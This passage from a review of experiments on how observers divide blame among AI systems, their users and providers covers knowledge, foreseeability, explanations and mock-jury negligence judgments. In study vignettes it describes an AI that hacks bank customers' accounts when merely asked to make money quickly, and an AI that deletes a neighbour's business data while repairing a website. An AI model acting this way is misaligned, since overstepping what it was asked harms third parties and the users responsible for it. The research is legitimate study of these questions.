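The participants were probably the ones who knew about AI, but the wording could also mean that the user in the story did, in which case the experiment tested the effect of the decision-maker's knowledge. Who cared about the topic is even less clear, because the abstract describes it as "very important to that person" without having mentioned a person. If the person was the participant, the result is about how people judge failures in matters they care about. If it was the user in the story, participants may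 have felt sorry for her because the technology failed on something that mattered to her, or they may have thought that she should have checked the advice more carefully because it mattered.

It is also unclear whether Tsumura and Yamada measured participants' knowledge or assigned it. The word "prior" suggests that participants already had the knowledge, but "increased" suggests that knowledge caused the change, which the experiment could properly establish only by assigning knowledge.

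If the researchers measured knowledge of AI, for instance with a questionnaire, the people who scored high may also have been younger, better educated or more enthusiastic about technology, or have differed from the rest in other ways. If younger people distrust technology companies, age alone could produce the result. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they recorded them. A questionnaire may also capture confidence, since people who say they understand AI do not always understand it.

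Importance would have the same problem if participants rated it themselves. If the topics were about AI, as one phrase in the abstract could mean, the people who knew most about AI might also have cared most about the topics. The apparent effects of knowledge and importance could then be largely the same effect.

The researchers could remove most of these doubts by giving a short lesson on how AI systems work to half of the participants, chosen at random. The two groups would then be alike on average in age, education and attitude, so a difference in their judgments would be due to the lesson. But a lesson on how companies train AI models might lead people to blame the provider more simply by reminding them of the company, rather than by improving their understanding. The researchers could check for this by having the comparison group read about the same company without learning anything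 about the technology.

### Average effects and interactions

Tsumura and Yamada used a mixed design, in which at least one factor varies between participants, so different people see different versions, and at least one varies within participants, so everyone sees every version. For example, half of the participants might take the lesson on AI, and everyone might then judge one failure on an important topic and another on an unimportant one. Some people judge more harshly than others, but comparing two judgments by the same person cancels this out, so the comparison can detect smaller effects. But people who see both versions may guess what the researchers are looking for.

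Tsumura and Yamada used an analysis of variance, which can test the average effect of each factor, called a main effect, and whether the factors interact. Main effects can be misleading by themselves. The following table gives invented ratings of a provider's responsibility, from 0 to 100.

| Observers | Unimportant topic | Important topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know little about AI | 40 | 50 | 45 |
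| Know a lot about AI | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | |

Knowledge adds 20 points to the provider's responsibility when the topic is important and none when it is unimportant, for an average of 10. Importance adds 20 points on average. A researcher could truthfully report that both factors increase the provider's responsibility, but this would omit that knowledge has an effect only when the topic is important.

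If the observers who know little instead gave ratings of 35 and 55, and the others gave 45 and 65, every average in the table would stay the same, but knowledge would add 10 points whatever the topic. The published results would fit either set of numbers. The difference would matter to a provider, because in the first case an informed public would judge it more harshly only on topics people care about, and in the second case on every topic.

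The lack of a reported interaction does not show that there was none. If both factors varied between participants, with 147 people in each of the four groups and the same spread of ratings as before, an interaction would have to reach about half a point on the seven-point scale to be significant, twice the size needed for a main effect.

The unnamed third factor may have been whether the assistant was a program or a robot. It may instead have been the party being judged, since each participant could easily have rated the user, the AI and the provider. In that case, if knowledge raised the ratings of the AI and the provider but not the user's, the result would be an interaction between knowledge and the party judged, and the user's rating would be essential to the finding.

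### Why informed observers might hold the provider more responsible

People who know about AI may have a better idea of who makes and controls it. They know that a company chose the training data and decided when the product was ready to sell, so they can blame the company, which a less informed observer might overlook. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* rated the user as less of a cause when the story included a developer. So if this explanation is right, the provider's rating should rise with knowledge while the user's stays the same or falls.

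This explanation does not easily account for the rise in the AI's rating, because someone who sees the company behind a machine has less reason to blame the machine. People may be treating the AI as a stand-in for its maker. Schoenherr and Thomson similarly suggest that people may trust an AI as a proxy for trusting its developer.

Alternatively, informed people may expect AI to perform better, and so see the same failure as a worse breach of what it should have done. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) makes this plausible. In its first two studies, people blamed an agent more if it had violated a norm, and this effect was no different for machines than for humans. In the third, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other. If knowledge raises the standard people hold AI to, informed people should blame the AI more for a failure and the user less, because the user had good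 reason to rely on the system.

But knowledge can also lower expectations. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court cases won't be surprised when one does, and may be scathing about a colleague who failed to check. Knowledge of that kind should lead people to hold the user more responsible and the AI less, but Tsumura and Yamada found the opposite effect on the AI's responsibility.

Another explanation, which follows from the account of blame in terms of obligation and capacity, is that informed people can think of more ways to prevent the failure. An expert can list tests the provider could have run and safeguards it could have built in, but also checks the user could have made. If this explanation is right, knowledge should increase blame for both the provider and the user.

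The table sets out what each explanation predicts as observers' knowledge increases.

| Explanation | AI system's rating | Provider's rating | User's rating | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They know who builds and controls the system | Same or lower | Higher | Same or lower | Usually lower |
| They expect more of the system | Higher | Higher | Same or lower | Lower |
| They see more ways to prevent the failure | Higher, if the system could have caught its own error | Higher | Higher | Higher, lower or the same |

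The higher ratings for both the AI and the provider fit the second and third explanations better than the first, but only the user's rating could distinguish the second from the third. The user's share of the total responsibility would be a poor substitute, because it would drop if knowledge raised the other two ratings and hers stayed the same. Tsumura and Yamada describe the importance result as an increase in "shared responsibility" for the developer or provider, which could mean either a share of a fixed total or a separate score.

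Researchers could also test the third explanation directly by asking people what each party should have done. A suitable question comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), in which participants acting as jurors considered whether the AI's user, the victim and the deployer should each have prevented the harm because of their role, a promise or an earlier warning. If people who know more about AI answered yes more often for both the user and the deployer, that would support the third explanation. However, the study treats the AI system and its deployer as a single party, and a test of the knowledge result would need to separate them.

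### Knowledge of AI and beliefs about it

It is hard to say how typical the knowledge result is, partly because knowing about AI is different from having views about it. Tanibe and Karasawa (2021) studied such views in *The attribution of responsibility to the manufacturer and/or user after an accident*. Participants read about a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, then judged how far the manufacturer and the user caused the death and were responsible for it. People who believed that autonomous machines have mental capacities, such as intentions, tended to see the manufacturer as a cause.

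Participants who saw the AI as a cause also tended to see both the manufacturer and the user as causes, even though a machine with intentions of its own would seem to relieve its maker of some of the blame. Tanibe and Karasawa conclude that people do not think of an AI as acting independently of humans, even when they call it autonomous. The pattern resembles the knowledge result, in which the responsibility assigned to the AI and to its provider rose together. Experimenters should also measure beliefs separately from knowledge, because an engineer and a science-fiction fan might both hold the manufacturer responsible, the engineer because she knows how the car works and the fan because he thinks it has a mind.

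Different sources of knowledge might have opposite effects. A software developer knows a lot about AI but can also imagine releasing a product that fails, so under Shaver's version of defensive attribution, she should hold the provider less responsible. A doctor who has used diagnostic software for years can more easily imagine being the user, so she should hold the user less responsible. If a study grouped them together as knowledgeable participants, their biases could cancel out, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that knowledge has no effect. A useful study would therefore record people's occupations and experience with AI, as well as their scores on a test of AI literacy, meaning a basic understanding of how the technology works and where it fails.

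### Whether the results travel between countries

Tsumura and Yamada both work in Japan but do not state where their participants lived. This could matter because Japanese and American observers seem to divide responsibility differently. Between 2019 and 2024, Yuriko Zemba of Waseda University ran online experiments in both countries on harm caused by AI. According to the summary in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, Japanese participants tended to emphasise the user's responsibility for an AI's actions rather than the manufacturer's. They also saw less difference than Americans did between the mental and moral abilities of an AI and those of a human or an organisation.

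In both countries, people thought that AI had less ability to think, feel and act morally than a human or an organisation. They were also more likely to extend responsibility to a range of parties when an AI had caused the harm. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the differences between the countries could be slight.

Knowledge can have the same effect on observers who start from different ratings. Suppose that knowledge raises the provider's rating from 40 to 50 in Japan and from 60 to 70 in the United States. Americans hold the provider more responsible, but knowledge adds 10 points in both countries. Knowledge would have less effect in the United States if even uninformed Americans already thought of the manufacturer first. Researchers would have to test for an interaction between country and knowledge to find out whether the effect differs, which Zemba's comparison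 does not do.

It also matters which sense of responsibility is meant. In the self-driving car study, people who saw the AI as a cause believed that the manufacturer should solve the problem. Tanibe and Karasawa interpret this as a duty to put things right, whether or not the manufacturer was responsible for the accident. If their participants were Japanese, which seems likely for a study in a Japanese journal, this need not conflict with Zemba's finding. The same person can hold the driver responsible for what the car did and still expect the manufacturer to fix the problem.

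Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *the effects of artificial intelligence and victims deservingness*, gave 1,098 Chinese citizens stories about errors in public services. Participants assigned less blame when an AI had made the decision or assisted with it. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that people blamed AI drivers more than human ones. The difference might be due to the participants' nationality or to the setting, which was public services in one study and road accidents in the other.

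It would be better to run one experiment in several countries, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues did in four for *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. Even then, the translation would need care. Tsumura and Yamada write that knowledge increased the "pursuit of responsibility", which may be a literal rendering of *sekinin tsuikyū*, a common Japanese expression for calling someone to account. That is closer to blame than to causation or duty. If Japanese participants were asked about calling someone to account and Americans were asked who was "responsible", researchers could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a cultural difference.

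## What the human decision-maker knew or should have known

Human decision-makers also differ in what they know. A dermatologist who has used a diagnostic system for years and a nurse who first saw it that morning may approve the same wrong result. Observers might blame the dermatologist more because she was better able to notice the error, or blame the nurse more for relying on a system she did not understand.

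Philosophers since Aristotle have placed two conditions on responsibility, and *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) applies them to AI. The person must originate the action and have enough control over it (the control condition), and she must know what she is doing (the knowledge condition). Aristotle listed several things people may not know about their own actions, including whom they are affecting and what instrument they are using. Coeckelbergh points out that philosophers often overlook the instrument. A judge who relies on a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending without knowing how the program reached it does not, in one sense, know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh considers this at least a morally problematic overreliance on the program, and perhaps a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility.

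The knowledge condition for responsibility cannot require a complete understanding of the AI system, because even the developers of a machine-learning system often cannot trace how it reached a particular result. Coeckelbergh asks whether the decision-maker could give reasons to the people her decision affects. A judge who keeps someone in prison should be able to tell him why. She does not need to explain every calculation, but saying that a program gave him a high score is a poor answer if she has no idea what the score depends on.

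People can fail the knowledge condition innocently or through their own fault. Actual knowledge is what the person was aware of when she acted. Culpable ignorance is a lack of knowledge that is her own fault, for instance because she skipped the training. Foreseeability is how far she could have anticipated the outcome, given what she knew or should have known. It can be general or specific. For example, someone may be able to foresee that a system will make mistakes, but not the particular mistake it makes today.

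### Three users of the same faulty system

Suppose a skin clinic uses an AI system to sort photographs into harmless and suspicious. The system does well with moles, but it often mistakes melanoma under a fingernail, a dangerous cancer, for a bruise. Three staff members each approve such a mistake, and each of their patients loses months of treatment.

Nadia is a nurse in her first week. The clinic told her to follow the system's results and gave her no training or warning. Omar is a dermatologist who took a course on the system. The course notes describe the problem with fingernails, but he never read them. He had plenty of time, and would have recognised the cancer if he had looked at the photograph himself. Ruth is an equally good dermatologist who read a warning about fingernails the week before. But on the day in question the clinic allowed her only a minute per patient, too little time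 to examine a nail properly.

| | Knew about the weakness | Should have known about it | Could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | No | No | No |
| Omar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Not in the time she had |

Ruth knew the most, but Omar has the weakest defence on the obligation-and-capacity account of blame, because he could easily have caught the error and his ignorance was his own fault. Nadia has the strongest defence, because the clinic put her in a position where she could neither doubt the system nor check it. An observer would therefore have good reason to blame the clinic rather than her.

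Omar could reply that his only real fault was not reading the notes. He could add that a colleague who also didn't read them, but never encountered a melanoma under a nail, was just luckier, as the pharmacist was on the day her patient had no allergy.

Ruth's responsibility depends on what else she was free to do. If she could have booked the patient for a longer appointment, she had a way to prevent the harm, and failing to use it is worse because she knew about the danger. If the clinic forbade longer appointments, she could do little about the danger even though she knew about it.

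### Users who were unaware of the programming

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm caused by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed a human driver or soldier more than someone who used an autonomous vehicle or handed a duty to a robot. They blamed the human less, and the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more, when the human was less involved in the harm or unaware of the programming that led to it.

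The same pattern appeared whether participants rated each party's blame separately or divided a fixed total. The fixed total therefore cannot explain the shift, and participants seem to have thought worse of the companies when the user was unaware. Based on these results, observers would probably blame Nadia somewhat less and the clinic or the provider more.

But it is hard to tell how much of the excuse comes from ignorance. Someone who does not know how a company programmed her car also had no chance to object to the programming, so she lacks control as well as knowledge. Control matters to observers. In an earlier study (2019), McManus and Rutchick found that an autonomous car's features affected how responsible people held its buyer for a deadly crash. They interpret this as support for the idea that moral judgments depend on agency and on actively doing something. To isolate the effect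 of knowledge, researchers could describe two owners of the same car with the same settings, only one of whom has read the manual page that explains how the car behaves in an emergency.

### Foreseeing harm and deserving blame

Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), found that when a human and a machine are both involved in a harm, people do not always put more blame on the one that could foresee it. They gave 298 participants a story about a patient who harms herself a few hours after a session with a therapist. The therapist is either Ben, who works for a helpline, or BeBetter, an AI assistant. A clinician, Carol, recommended the service to the patient, and its founder, Alex, either trained Ben or developed BeBetter. Depending on the version, the therapist calms the patient down, follows a script or is uncaring. Participants rated Alex,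 Carol and the therapist from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the outcome, how blameworthy each was, and how foreseeable the outcome was to each.

When the therapist was uncaring or followed a script, participants thought Ben could foresee the harm better than BeBetter could, but they did not blame him significantly more. Qiao and colleagues suggest this may reflect a bias against AI, in which people hold it accountable even when they think it lacked the knowledge to anticipate what happened.

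Another possibility is that some of the blame for BeBetter was meant for Alex. In the same versions, participants thought Alex was better able than BeBetter to foresee the harm. They blamed an uncaring Ben much more than the founder who had trained him, but they did not blame BeBetter significantly more than the founder who had developed it. One participant objected that BeBetter was only a program and could not be culpable. But about 50 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in blame between Ben and BeBetter.

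Among the humans, foresight and blame were more closely linked. Participants thought an uncaring Ben was better able to foresee the harm than Alex or Carol, and they blamed him more. His conduct was also worse, so his foresight may not be why they blamed him more. Some participants also criticised Carol for what she had failed to find out. One wrote that she should have done more research into how BeBetter treats its patients before recommending it. On that view, Carol was to blame for her ignorance of the tool she was using.

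*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* measured the same judgments in a story about a bank. A user named Henry asks an AI system for money, and the system gets it by hacking into customers' accounts. In one version Henry tells it to hack the bank, and in another he only asks it to "generate money quickly". The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Just over 50 people read each version.

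| Henry's request | Henry: could foresee the outcome | Henry: blame | AI: could foresee the outcome | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | 81 | 87 | 52 | 47 |
| Generate money quickly | 42 | 50 | 69 | 74 |

Each party receives more blame in the version where foreseeability is higher for that party. However, a man who orders a hack both foresees and intends it, so the extra blame may be for his intention.

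Participants' ratings of the AI also make it unclear what they meant by foreseeability. In both versions the AI system carries out the hack, so it should be about equally able to predict that customers will lose money. But participants thought it was better able to predict this when it had chosen the method. They may have first decided who was to blame and then credited that party with foresight. If people reason in that order, a correlation between ratings of foreseeability and blame is poor evidence that foresight leads to blame.

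A later experiment in the same series added a developer and came close to comparing actual knowledge with culpable ignorance. In one version, the developer found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. The 159 participants judged the two developers about equally causal and blameworthy.

However, the study varied the user along with the developer. It paired the developer who knew about the danger with a user who ordered the hack, and the developer who had not looked with a user who only wanted money. The malicious user could have drawn blame away from the knowing developer and hidden a difference in blame between the two developers. In the version with the malicious user, participants thought the developer was better able than the user to foresee the outcome, but they blamed the user more. The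 researchers suggest that participants were thinking of general foreseeability, meaning that the developer should have expected some attack of this kind but not this particular one.

### Whether using AI excuses a mistake

Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, set out two competing predictions about how people judge a colleague who makes a mistake at work while using AI. Using AI might excuse her, because the error may come from a part of the work that she did not do and could not see into. Or it might count against her, because it is well known that AI makes things up, so she has a duty to check its output. A mistake then makes her look careless or lazy.

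Magni and Tang tested these predictions on 341 business students in Singapore, who imagined preparing a presentation from a colleague's spreadsheet. The colleague, Alex, had gotten help with the formulas from either ChatGPT or a friend. The spreadsheet was either correct or contained obvious mistakes, such as misspelled months and unrealistic values. The students first calculated financial ratios from it, so they would notice anything wrong, and then judged Alex.

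The students held Alex more responsible when ChatGPT helped (5.20 on average) than when a friend did (4.87), which supports the duty to verify. Poor work lowered their evaluation of Alex more if they held Alex more responsible, but the consequences were modest. Magni and Tang's estimates imply that the added responsibility from using ChatGPT increased the penalty for poor work by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

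The comparison with a friend makes the result harder to interpret. Alex may have seemed more responsible with ChatGPT only because a friend who gets a formula wrong can take some of the responsibility, while many people would not give any to ChatGPT. Nyilasy and colleagues' lending studies, in which people held the human more responsible when working with an AI teammate than with a human one, have the same ambiguity. Adding a version in which Alex works alone would help. Alex should seem more responsible with ChatGPT than alone if the duty to verify adds responsibility, and about equally responsible in both cases if the friend was merely sharing it.

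The difference in responsibility is also an average over correct and faulty spreadsheets, although neglecting a duty to verify should matter mainly when there is an error to find. The argument for this duty assumes that Alex knew ChatGPT could be wrong, but Alex's knowledge did not vary between versions of the story. Students might be more lenient towards an Alex who had never used ChatGPT before than towards one who had caught it miscalculating the previous week.

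The mistakes were easy to find, since anyone who read the spreadsheet would see a misspelled month. Alex's position was therefore like Omar's. Students might have been more forgiving if finding the mistakes had required an accountant and an afternoon of work.

### Duties and warnings before a mock jury

Courts do not usually let people escape blame just because they did not know better. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 Americans a simplified version of negligence law, then asked them to act as jurors. An action counted as a fault if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. Harm was foreseeable if reasonable observers could foresee it from that kind of action, regardless of what the party happened to know. By that test, the harm to Omar's patient was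 foreseeable even if Omar sincerely believed that the system was reliable.

Each participant judged two of four stories involving the user of a generative AI system, the company that had developed and released it (the deployer), and a victim. The stories gave these parties different duties and knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote each story to suggest a particular division of fault.

| Story | The victim's knowledge | The user's knowledge or duty | Suggested shares: victim, deployer, user |
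|---|---|---|---|
| A fan posts fake recordings of a woman's voice, and a scammer uses one to trick her husband | No warning | Had accepted forum rules against sharing such recordings | 20%, 0%, 80% |
| A man damages his kidneys by following a friend's advice to fast, given with an AI diet plan | Knew of his kidney condition and ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor | Did not know of the condition, but should not have given medical advice | 50%, 0%, 50% |
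| An editor uploads an author's novel to an AI system, which later reveals parts of it | Forgot his publisher's advice to share only a view-only link | Knew that he should ask before uploading | 10%, 45%, 45% |
| An AI system repairing a restaurant's website deletes a neighbour's business data | Ignored two emails that recommended backups and labels | Had no technical skills and no duty to manage the server | 50%, 25%, 25% |

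In the stories about the voice and the novel, participants' average division of fault was close to what each story was meant to suggest. They assigned more fault than suggested to the man who fasted (64%) and less to the owner of the deleted data (41%).

The man who fasted had been warned and knew something about himself that his friend did not. That may be why participants judged him so harshly, but the stories differ in too many other ways to be sure. Nguyen and colleagues did not assign warnings at random, and the warnings were mostly advice to victims on protecting themselves, not information for users about how the AI might fail, so their study provides little evidence about someone like Ruth.

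Before dividing the fault, participants judged whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm, for instance because of a warning, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. In 84% of the comparisons between two parties who had caused the harm by accident, the one with more of these two features received at least as much fault as the other. If participants' shares had been assigned to the parties at random, the figure would have been about 58%. But when two parties had the same features, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. These features therefore predicted quite well who would receive more fault, but not how much more. This suggests that a warning matters because it gives someone a duty, which is only one of the two features.

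At first, participants could also assign fault to the AI system, and 36% did so in at least one story. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the system could not legally bear any fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, the share of the user, the victim or both went up, so the deployer did not take on all of the AI's share. In 27%, the increase was larger than it would have been if everyone's share had grown proportionally. Users and victims can therefore be assigned extra fault for reasons unrelated to what they knew.

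A few participants also seem to have decided on a verdict first and then adjusted their view of what was foreseeable to fit it. In the final part of the experiment, some learned of a rule under which a victim with any fault at all receives no compensation. One of them then reduced the author's share from 20% to zero, explaining that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Another learned that a company with at least 51% of the fault might have to pay all the compensation. This participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, although the story contained no such assurance. Changes that crossed one of these legal thresholds were rare, occurring in 10 of 258 verdicts.

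### From knowing that a system can fail to noticing that it has

It is tempting to conclude that the more a decision-maker knows about an AI system, the more responsible she is for its errors. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only so far as she knew, or should have known, what she was doing.
2. The more she knows about an AI system, the better she can foresee that it will sometimes fail.
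3. If she can foresee that it will sometimes fail, she can detect a failure when it happens.
4. If she could have detected a failure and did not stop it, she is more responsible for the harm.

The first premise comes from the knowledge condition, and experience with a system plausibly teaches people that it makes mistakes. Observers also seem to accept that missing a chance to prevent harm adds to blame, as the mock jurors did. The weak point is the inference that someone who can foresee that a system will sometimes fail can also detect a particular failure.

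Suppose the clinic's system sorts 1,000 photographs a week and gets 50 wrong, and Ruth has time to recheck 100 of them and recognises every error she looks at. If she knows only that the system is wrong 5% of the time, she has to choose photographs at random and will catch about 5 errors. If she also knows that 40 of the errors are among the week's 100 photographs of fingernails, she can recheck those and catch 40. The overall error rate may affect how much she trusts the system, but it gives her almost no help in finding the errors.

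Knowing where a system fails is also different from being able to recognise a failure. An engineer who built the clinic's system may know which photographs it misclassifies but be unable to tell a melanoma from a bruise, whereas Omar can tell them apart without knowing anything about the system. If an experiment describes one user as an "expert" and another as a "novice", participants will therefore decide for themselves whether the two differ in knowledge of the system, skill at the task, or both. Training, which some laws require, would make a user better able to prevent harm only if it helped her find or recognise errors. A course that taught her only that AI is fallible would make her look more blameworthy but would not make her patients much safer.

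A defender of the argument could reply that people who know a system is unreliable have duties even if they cannot spot its individual errors. They can stop using it, use it only for easy cases, or warn others. This is a good reply, and it explains why a developer who cannot see patients' photographs may still be responsible for releasing a system with a known fault. But the developer is then at fault for releasing the system, and a user would be at fault for continuing to rely on it, not for missing a particular melanoma.

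It also makes responsibility depend on authority, not just knowledge. The clinic's director can withdraw the system or allow more time for photographs of nails. Ruth can perhaps only tell the director that a minute is too short. Once she has, the director knows this too and has the authority to act on it.

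## What people are told about the AI system: explanations and error rates

Ruth knew that the clinic's system misread fingernails because she had seen a warning before seeing the patient. A juror in a lawsuit over the missed melanoma might first hear of the problem at the trial. A decision-maker who is told how a system fails may have a chance to prevent harm, while an observer can only use that information to judge what she did. An observer who has just learned of a fault may also forget that someone like Nadia never knew about it.

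Information about a particular AI system also differs from the general knowledge of AI that Tsumura and Yamada studied. Someone who understands how companies train AI models may not know that a particular system confuses melanomas with bruises, while a patient who knows nothing about AI can learn this from a single sentence. Researchers have tested two kinds of information about particular systems: explanations, which give the reason for a result, and error rates, which describe how often results of that kind are wrong.

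### What an explanation can reveal

Suppose the clinic's system classes a melanoma under a fingernail as a bruise and displays an explanation. The explanation might be that none of the training photographs showed a nail, which reveals a cause of the error that the provider controlled. It might instead highlight a ruler beside the finger as the part of the photograph that most influenced the result. Anyone who glanced at the highlighting could have seen that something was wrong. Or the explanation might be that the system compared 200 features of the photograph with 40,000 earlier cases, which sounds impressive but doesn't help anyone check the result.

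The table gives the likely effect of each on observers' ratings, if the user followed the system's advice.

| What the explanation does | User's rating | AI system's rating | Provider's rating | Shares move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a cause that the provider controlled | Same | Same | Higher | Towards the provider |
| Shows that the user could have caught the error | Higher | Same | Same | Towards the user |
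| Makes the system look competent | Same or lower | Same or higher | Same or higher | Away from the user, if any rating changes |

One explanation can have several of these effects. If the user reads in time that the system was never trained on nails, she also has a reason to distrust the result, so responsibility ratings may rise for both her and the provider. An experiment that only compares giving an explanation with giving none could therefore find no average effect, even though the content of the explanation matters a great deal.

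### When the explanation is discriminatory

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three vignette experiments, with 1,153 participants in total, that varied what people were told about an AI system. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and its user each deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The user was an organisation that let the system decide alone.

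In Study 1, a software firm's AI system rejects a job applicant named Taylor. Depending on the version, the rejection email gives no reason, says that she lacks experience, or says that she is a woman. In Studies 2 and 3, a hospital's AI system classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient and leaves her waiting for eight hours, although her symptoms suggest a heart attack or, in some versions of Study 3, kidney failure. The system either gives no reason or cites her having no earlier illnesses, her gender or, in Study 3 only, her race.

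| Study | Reason given | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hiring (209 people) | None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| | Ordinary | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| 2: hospital (406 people) | None | 3.62 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
| | Ordinary | 3.04 | 3.96 | 4.54 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.71 | 4.96 | 5.06 |
| 3: hospital (538 people) | None | 3.05 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
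| | Ordinary | 3.19 | 4.02 | 4.69 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.17 | 4.88 | 4.93 |

Compared with no explanation, an ordinary reason did not significantly change how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory reason increased blame of the developer in every study. The evidence on users is weaker. Blame of the firm in Study 1 rose by over a point, but blame of the hospital rose by only about 0.3 points in each of the later studies, which could be due to chance. When Lima and colleagues combined the three studies, they found that a discriminatory reason reliably increased blame of users, but by less than it increased blame of developers.

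The AI system's rating hardly changed, but its share of the blame in the hiring case fell from 30% to 24% because the other two ratings went up. One would expect this from an explanation that reveals a cause. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, and developers control how a system reaches its decisions.

However, turning someone down because she is a woman is a worse act than turning her down for inexperience, and participants rated it as less fair. To separate the effect of learning the reason from the effect of the discrimination itself, the system would have to discriminate in every version of the story, with only some participants told about it. The explanation also gave the firm no obvious chance to step in, because it appeared in an email to Taylor. The firm might have looked much worse if someone there had read the explanation before the email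 went out.

The hospital studies also varied whether Taylor recovered or died after the same error and, unlike the lending studies, had participants rate each party separately. In Study 3, her death raised the AI system's blame from 2.74 to 3.54, the developer's from 4.02 to 4.47 and the hospital's from 4.35 to 5.17. The hospital's share of the total stayed at 39%, while the AI system's rose from 25% to 27% and the developer's fell from 36% to 34%. The worse outcome therefore raised everyone's blame but barely changed how it was divided, at least where an AI system decides alone and the user is an institution. It is still unknown whether the same holds for a doctor who reviews the system's advice.

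People's existing beliefs about machines seem to have mattered more than anything the researchers told them. Of the 993 participants whose written reasons Lima and colleagues could classify, 174 rejected the idea of blaming an AI system, and they gave it almost no blame. A statistical model accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the AI system when it included participants' reasons, but only 3% when it did not. The comparison is partly circular, because someone who writes that "the system is to blame" is restating a high rating in words. Even so, beliefs about machines may be hard to change. In Study 3, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the system had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, and this barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision.

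### Explanations for people who used the system themselves

The mushroom experiments by Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues appear to contradict this. The first, with 410 people, used much the same task and story about a poisoned friend as the second. About half the participants saw only the app's answer. The rest also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that most influenced the answer, together with similar photographs from the app's training data. On the seven-point scale, people who saw these explanations blamed the AI system less than those who didn't (3.72 compared with 4.15). They blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 compared with 5.34), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

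Leichtmann and colleagues considered whether people without explanations had used the app as a scapegoat. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of a photograph shows that there is a problem, so users who have seen such maps can less easily claim that nobody could have known. But if scapegoating were the reason, people with explanations should also have blamed themselves more, and they did not reliably do so.

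The second experiment tested three types of explanation separately. None significantly reduced blame for the AI system, so the original result did not replicate. The table compares the two sets of studies. Its last row shows how much an ordinary explanation changed the AI system's rating on a seven-point scale.

| | Lima and colleagues | Leichtmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision | An AI system alone | The participant, advised by an app |
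| Who judged it | An uninvolved reader | The participant |
| What the explanation was about | The decision that caused the harm | Earlier results from the same app |
| Form | One sentence | Heat maps, similar photographs, or both |
| Change in the AI system's rating | −0.57, −0.58 and +0.14 | −0.43, then −0.10 to −0.19 |

The studies differ mainly in which results were statistically significant. In their first two studies, Lima and colleagues recorded larger drops than the one in the first mushroom experiment, but they had fewer people in each group and more widely scattered ratings, so they could not rule out chance. Together, the results are compatible with a small reduction in blame for the AI system or with none. A discriminatory reason had a much larger effect on blame for the developer, which rose by a point or more in two of the three studies.

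Using a system oneself might still change the effect of an explanation, because only a user can judge from experience whether she would have noticed the error. One hint of this comes from the mushroom experiments, where participants who saw similar photographs, which they could check the mushroom against, blamed themselves more than those who saw no explanation (4.95 against 4.61). The difference was significant on its own (p = .02) but not after a correction for testing three types of explanation (p = .15).

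The story about the sick friend did not include the app's explanation for the poisonous mushroom, so participants had to guess whether that explanation would have alerted them to the error. That guess may matter more than whether the app gave an explanation at all, because blame in these experiments varied with what people thought each party should and could have done. Researchers could test this by showing participants the heat map for the poisonous mushroom, with the highlighting either on the mushroom or on the grass next to it.

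### Explanations that persuade the user

An explanation can also affect what a user does before anything goes wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI system's recommendation, and 102 of them also saw how the car's features had contributed to it. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the system was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

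On average, participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation about once in the twelve tasks, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. Those who found the system more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome. Participants who considered it more competent or held it more responsible followed more wrong recommendations. But among people with similar levels of trust who put similar responsibility on the system, those who found it more transparent followed fewer wrong recommendations. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people notice errors but also leads them to hand over responsibility and check less carefully, which is consistent with the "looks competent" row of the earlier table.

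The experiment does not establish that explanations caused people to hand over responsibility. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random. Receiving one had a correlation of 0.10 with holding the system responsible, and about the same with following wrong advice. Both are below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 200. The stronger correlations are between what participants did during the tasks and the opinions they reported afterwards. Someone who had kept deferring to the system might well decide later that it was responsible for the outcome.

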